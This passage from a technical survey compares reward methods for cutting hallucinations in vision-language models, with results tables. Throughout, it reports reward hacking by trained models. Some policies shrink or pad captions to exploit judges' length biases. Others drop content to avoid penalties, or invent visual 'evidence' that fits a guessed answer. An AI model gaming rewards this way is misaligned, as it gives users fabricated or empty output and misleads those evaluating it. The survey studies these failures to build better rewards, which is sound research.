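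Penalising analysis didn't work either. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained InstructBLIP directly on the labelled passages with a variant of DPO. The share of true content rose to 83% when training ignored analysis, but stayed at 70% when training discouraged it. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a subjective remark, and they suspect that discouraging this ending made the model write more after it had no accurate details left to add.

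#### Replacing the annotators with models

Human labels for 16,000 descriptions are expensive, and new kinds of image would need new ones. Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, produced the labels automatically:

1. LLaVA describes a photograph, and a program splits the description into short segments.
2. ChatGPT breaks each segment into simple facts about objects, attributes and relations. If a segment mentions a cat on a red couch, the facts are that there is a cat, that there is a couch, that the couch is red and that the cat is on it.
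3. LLaVA 1.5 looks at the image and judges one fact at a time.
4. If any fact is wrong, the segment is labelled as containing a hallucination of that kind.

Jing and Du argue that a model is less likely to hallucinate when it only has to judge one short statement. Park and colleagues' results with direct questions support this.

Labels from 3,500 images were enough to train three reward models, one for each kind of error. During PPO, each model lowers the reward at the end of a segment it classifies as faulty. This gives the policy some information about where the error is, whereas Fact-RLHF gives a single score for the whole response.

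The table shows how often GPT-4 found a hallucination in the responses of 7B models on MMHal-Bench:

| Training | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.67 |
| Fact-RLHF | 0.68 |
| One reward model for whole responses, with AI labels | 0.60 |
| FGAIF | 0.36 |

The first rate and the average score of 1.76 both match LLaVA-SFT+'s, so FGAIF and Fact-RLHF seem to have started from the same model, which makes the comparison unusually direct. Fact-RLHF used human comparisons and captions and barely changed the number of hallucinated responses, while FGAIF used neither and cut it from about 64 to 35 out of 96. Even with so few questions, the difference is too large to be chance.

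The two methods differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't mean that captions are useless. The detailed feedback seems to have mattered most, since AI labels without it achieved much less (third row). FGAIF's advantage was also small on CHAIR_s, where 6.2% of its captions contained an invented object, compared with 7.0% of LLaVA-RLHF's.

FGAIF's reward models can only subtract points, so a policy can avoid penalties by making fewer claims, or claims too vague to count as facts. Jing and Du do not report coverage, but their model scored 93.6 on the detailed descriptions in LLaVA-Bench, compared with 79.0 for the 7B LLaVA-RLHF, so it probably had not stopped describing images.

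The labels may also share the policy's mistakes, a risk that is harder to see. Wang and colleagues warn that a reward based on AI labels inherits the labelling model's blind spots. Here, the labeller is a newer version of the policy. If both misread an image in the same way, the label will confirm the error, and training may reinforce it.

### Drawing the caption and comparing the pictures

Another way to check a caption is to generate an image from it and compare that image with the original photograph. If the caption mentions a tennis racket that isn't in the photograph, the image generator will probably draw one, and the comparison may reveal the error. *Exploiting Semantic Reconstruction to Mitigate Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a reward called ESREAL, which needs only the images.

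For each caption, SDXL Turbo, an image generator, draws four pictures, because a single drawing may be unrepresentative. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, then looks for each phrase from the caption in the drawings and in the original. The results determine three penalties for individual words:

- **Objects:** −1 if the detector finds the object in the drawing but not in the original.
- **Attributes:** (s − 1)/2, where s is the similarity between the object's region in the drawing and its region in the original, according to CLIP.
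- **Relations:** (cos θ − 1)/2 for a word such as "left", where θ is the angle between the directions from one object to the other in the two pictures.

If the caption puts a dog left of a couch but the photograph shows it directly to the right, θ is 180° and "left" gets a penalty of −1. If the directions match, there is no penalty.

The caption also receives a reward of (S + 1)/2 at the end, where S is the similarity between the two whole pictures. PPO uses a weighted sum of this reward and the penalties, along with the usual KL penalty.

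#### Why the whole-image reward matters

Kim and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA describes a man on a porch holding a tennis racket that isn't there. The penalties are −1 for the racket, −0.2 for the man and −0.3 for a bench, for a total of −1.5. The detector found the man and the bench in the photograph, but they were still penalized because the drawn versions looked different. Removing the racket from the caption would improve the total to −0.5. Naming no objects at all would improve it to 0, the best possible score if only penalties count.

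The whole-image reward, 0.8 in this example, gives the policy a reason to describe the scene. When Kim and colleagues removed it, InstructBLIP learned to write minimal text to avoid penalties. The table shows the average number of hallucinations per caption that GPT-4V found, along with CIDEr:

| Version | Objects | Attributes | Relations | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.23 | 0.14 | 1.05 | 5.99 |
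| Full ESREAL | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 7.85 |
| Without the whole-image reward | 0.68 | 0.04 | 1.40 | 3.83 |

A developer who counted only invented objects would have preferred the broken version. The problem shows up as a drop in CIDEr, but calculating CIDEr required human captions. It's less clear why mistakes about relations more than doubled compared with full ESREAL. Kim and colleagues suggest that the whole-image reward captures interactions between objects that the relation penalty misses.

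The full method worked well on two of the three models they tested:

| Model | CHAIR_s before | CHAIR_s after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Kim and colleagues write that coverage improved, but in their own figures it fell slightly or stayed the same. The whole-image reward seems to have prevented a collapse without fully removing the incentive to leave things out.

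The reward is also noisy. ESREAL tested it by having GPT-4 insert hallucinations into human captions, and the altered caption received the larger penalty in 78% of pairs. Errors in the generator, the detector or CLIP can affect the result. For instance, if the generator fails to draw an invented object, the object penalty doesn't apply. A true caption can also lose points if it omits a colour and the generator picks the wrong one.

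ESREAL works only for captioning, because the response has to describe the whole image. An answer such as "about four o'clock" doesn't give the generator enough detail to recreate the image.

### Testing whether a caption is useful

Another approach rewards a caption when someone who has only the caption could answer questions about the image. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares this reward with two simpler judges. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B was trained with UnifiedReward, a general reward model, its captions got shorter until the whole output was ":description". When an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored the captions, the policy instead learned to write long passages that had little to do with the image. Neither judge had any evidence beyond the image, and each had a length bias that the policy could exploit.

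CapRL gives the caption to a text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, along with multiple-choice questions about the image. If a question is about the colour of a frisbee and the caption mentions a red frisbee, the model can pick the right option. The reward is the share of questions the model answers correctly. CapRL shuffles the options each time because the model tends to favour certain positions.

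#### Who writes the questions

Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes questions and answers from each image. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B then tries each question with and without the image. Xing and colleagues keep a question only if the smaller model gets it right with the image and wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images with questions.

Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) extended the method to video in *CapRL++* and describe it as reference-free, which is correct in the sense that no person has to write anything about the images. But the questions and answers are still privileged context, because they give the scorer evidence about the image that the policy does not have. A model generates this evidence, as with VCap's captions and ContextRL's worked solutions, so the method works on an unlabelled photograph only if a capable model has examined it first.

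In CapRL, the policy starts from the same model that filters the questions, so every question that survives is one the untrained policy could already answer when asked directly. The filter removes many of the larger model's mistakes, but not those that both models make. It also removes questions about details the policy cannot see, so the reward mainly trains the policy to mention what it can already perceive.

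#### More detail, but not much more accuracy

Xing and colleagues tested the captions by having a text-only model use them to answer questions from 11 benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 48.3%, the same as with captions from the 72B model. Training with one question per image produced almost all of the gain that training with three did. However, this test closely resembles the reward and mostly shows how much information the captions contain.

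Yang and colleagues also scored the image captions for factuality and coverage separately:

| Model | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B before training | 79.3 | 59.3 |
| The same model after training | 80.5 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.8 | 69.7 |

Coverage rose by 14.4 points and factuality by 1.2. The trained model mentions more than the 72B model does, but it is less accurate.

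The reward makes this outcome likely. An invented dog lowers the reward only if it leads the text-only model to a wrong answer, and most captions contain many details that no question asks about. Guessing can also raise the reward. Suppose a question about a frisbee's colour has four options, and the text-only model picks at random when the caption doesn't help. A caption that omits the colour then scores 0.25 points on average, so the policy gains by naming any colour that is more than 25% likely to be right.

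A longer caption also has a better chance of containing the answer. In the video experiments, more than 30% of captions eventually hit the length limit when there was no reward for brevity. CapRL++ therefore adds a bonus that stays constant up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072. This kept the length under control, but that is still a generous allowance, and the captions became less precise:

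| Video benchmark | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that longer captions contain occasional hallucinations, but note that the benchmarks may also count true details as errors when the reference descriptions omit them. Both explanations are plausible, and the scores can't distinguish between them. The recall gain on Dream-1K also calls for some caution, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote both that test's detailed references and some of the training questions.

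### Using the policy's own description

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, apply a similar test without a second model. The policy first writes a description of the image, then its reasoning and an answer. In a second pass, the same policy receives only the question and its own description. If it reaches the right answer again, the description earns a reward:

r = 1 if the answer from the description matches the dataset answer, and 0 otherwise

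Li and colleagues call this self-rewarding, but it still needs the dataset answer. It does not need captions, object labels or a separate judge model. It cannot score responses to open-ended questions or to questions that nobody has answered. Its main advantage is that it adds little training time, since the second pass made training about a quarter longer.

The best comparison is with a model trained on the same 47,000 questions with a reward for the final answer only. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

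| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | With description reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

The description reward helped all three models, though for the Qwen models most of the improvement came from the answer reward. On HallusionBench, the description reward added 0.9 to 2.3 points.

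#### When a false description is good enough

The second pass does not use the image, so it tests whether a description is sufficient to answer the question but not whether it is true. In ContextRL's horse photograph, for example, the description with the invented pink horse still gives the correct total of four. Vision-SR1 would reward both the answer and the description, and training would make the model more likely to describe the invented horse.

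A policy could do this more systematically by guessing the answer from the question and writing a description that leads to that answer, whatever the image shows. Yao and colleagues include "evidence hacking" among their three main types of multimodal reward hacking, and their example of a correct chart answer with fabricated visual evidence has the same structure. The description reward may encourage this behaviour, because Vision-SR1 gives the policy a second reward for inventing details that support its guess, while an answer-only reward gives it nothing extra for doing so.

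The second pass does catch descriptions that leave out something important. If the policy describes the field and the fence but not the horses, it should have trouble counting the horses afterwards. This check can still fail, because the model may guess the number from the question both times.

Li and colleagues tried to measure whether the policy was relying on the image by counting how often the final answer was right even though Gemini 2.5 Flash could not reach it from the description. They report that the description reward lowered the average rate from 10.4% to 9.4% for the 3B model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7B model. But the results for the seven benchmarks in the same table average 9.1% without the reward and 8.4% with it for the 3B model, and 8.7% in both cases for the 7B model. The measure also shares a weakness with the reward, because an invented description that leads to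 the right answer counts as good perception.

### Comparing the substitutes

The methods differ in cost and in how independent their judgement is from the policy's own view of the image:

| Method | Main cost | Source of the judgement about the image | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-HalDetect | Human labels for 16,000 descriptions | People, through a reward model based on InstructBLIP | Objects, attributes, relations and implausible analysis |
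| FGAIF | AI labels for descriptions of 3,500 images | LLaVA 1.5, a close relative of the policy | Objects, attributes and relations |
| ESREAL | Four generated pictures for each caption | A detector, an image generator and CLIP | Objects, visible attributes and positions |
| CapRL | Questions from a much larger model | The larger model, after a filter by the policy's starting model | Errors and omissions that affect the questions |
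| Vision-SR1 | A second pass and a dataset answer | None | Omissions that affect the answer |

M-HalDetect has the most independent labels, but its reward model keeps InstructBLIP's image encoder unchanged. When InstructBLIP is also the policy, the labels can't restore details that the encoder loses. ESREAL's detector is more independent of the policy, but it makes its own mistakes.

Combining FGAIF's penalty for false claims with CapRL's reward for completeness might work better than either method alone, because FGAIF doesn't reward completeness and CapRL doesn't penalise most false claims. Object rewards improved in a similar way when they included coverage. The combined reward would need testing, because the policy might learn to add only the details that the questions usually cover.

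Reward models like those of M-HalDetect and FGAIF are the most practical for choosing between answers at deployment, since they need only the image, the prompt and the response. ESREAL can rank captions but not most other answers, and it has to generate several images for each caption. CapRL would need a large model to write questions about every new image, and it might be simpler to have that model answer the user. Vision-SR1's reward can't be computed because the right answer is unknown.

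Specialised images remain the hardest case. A general model that can't recognise a hairline crack in a turbine blade can't label it for FGAIF or write a reliable question about it for CapRL, and an image generator may not draw it accurately for ESREAL. M-HalDetect's approach could work if experts marked the errors in a few thousand descriptions. That would be a lot of work, but they would only have to do it once for each type of image.
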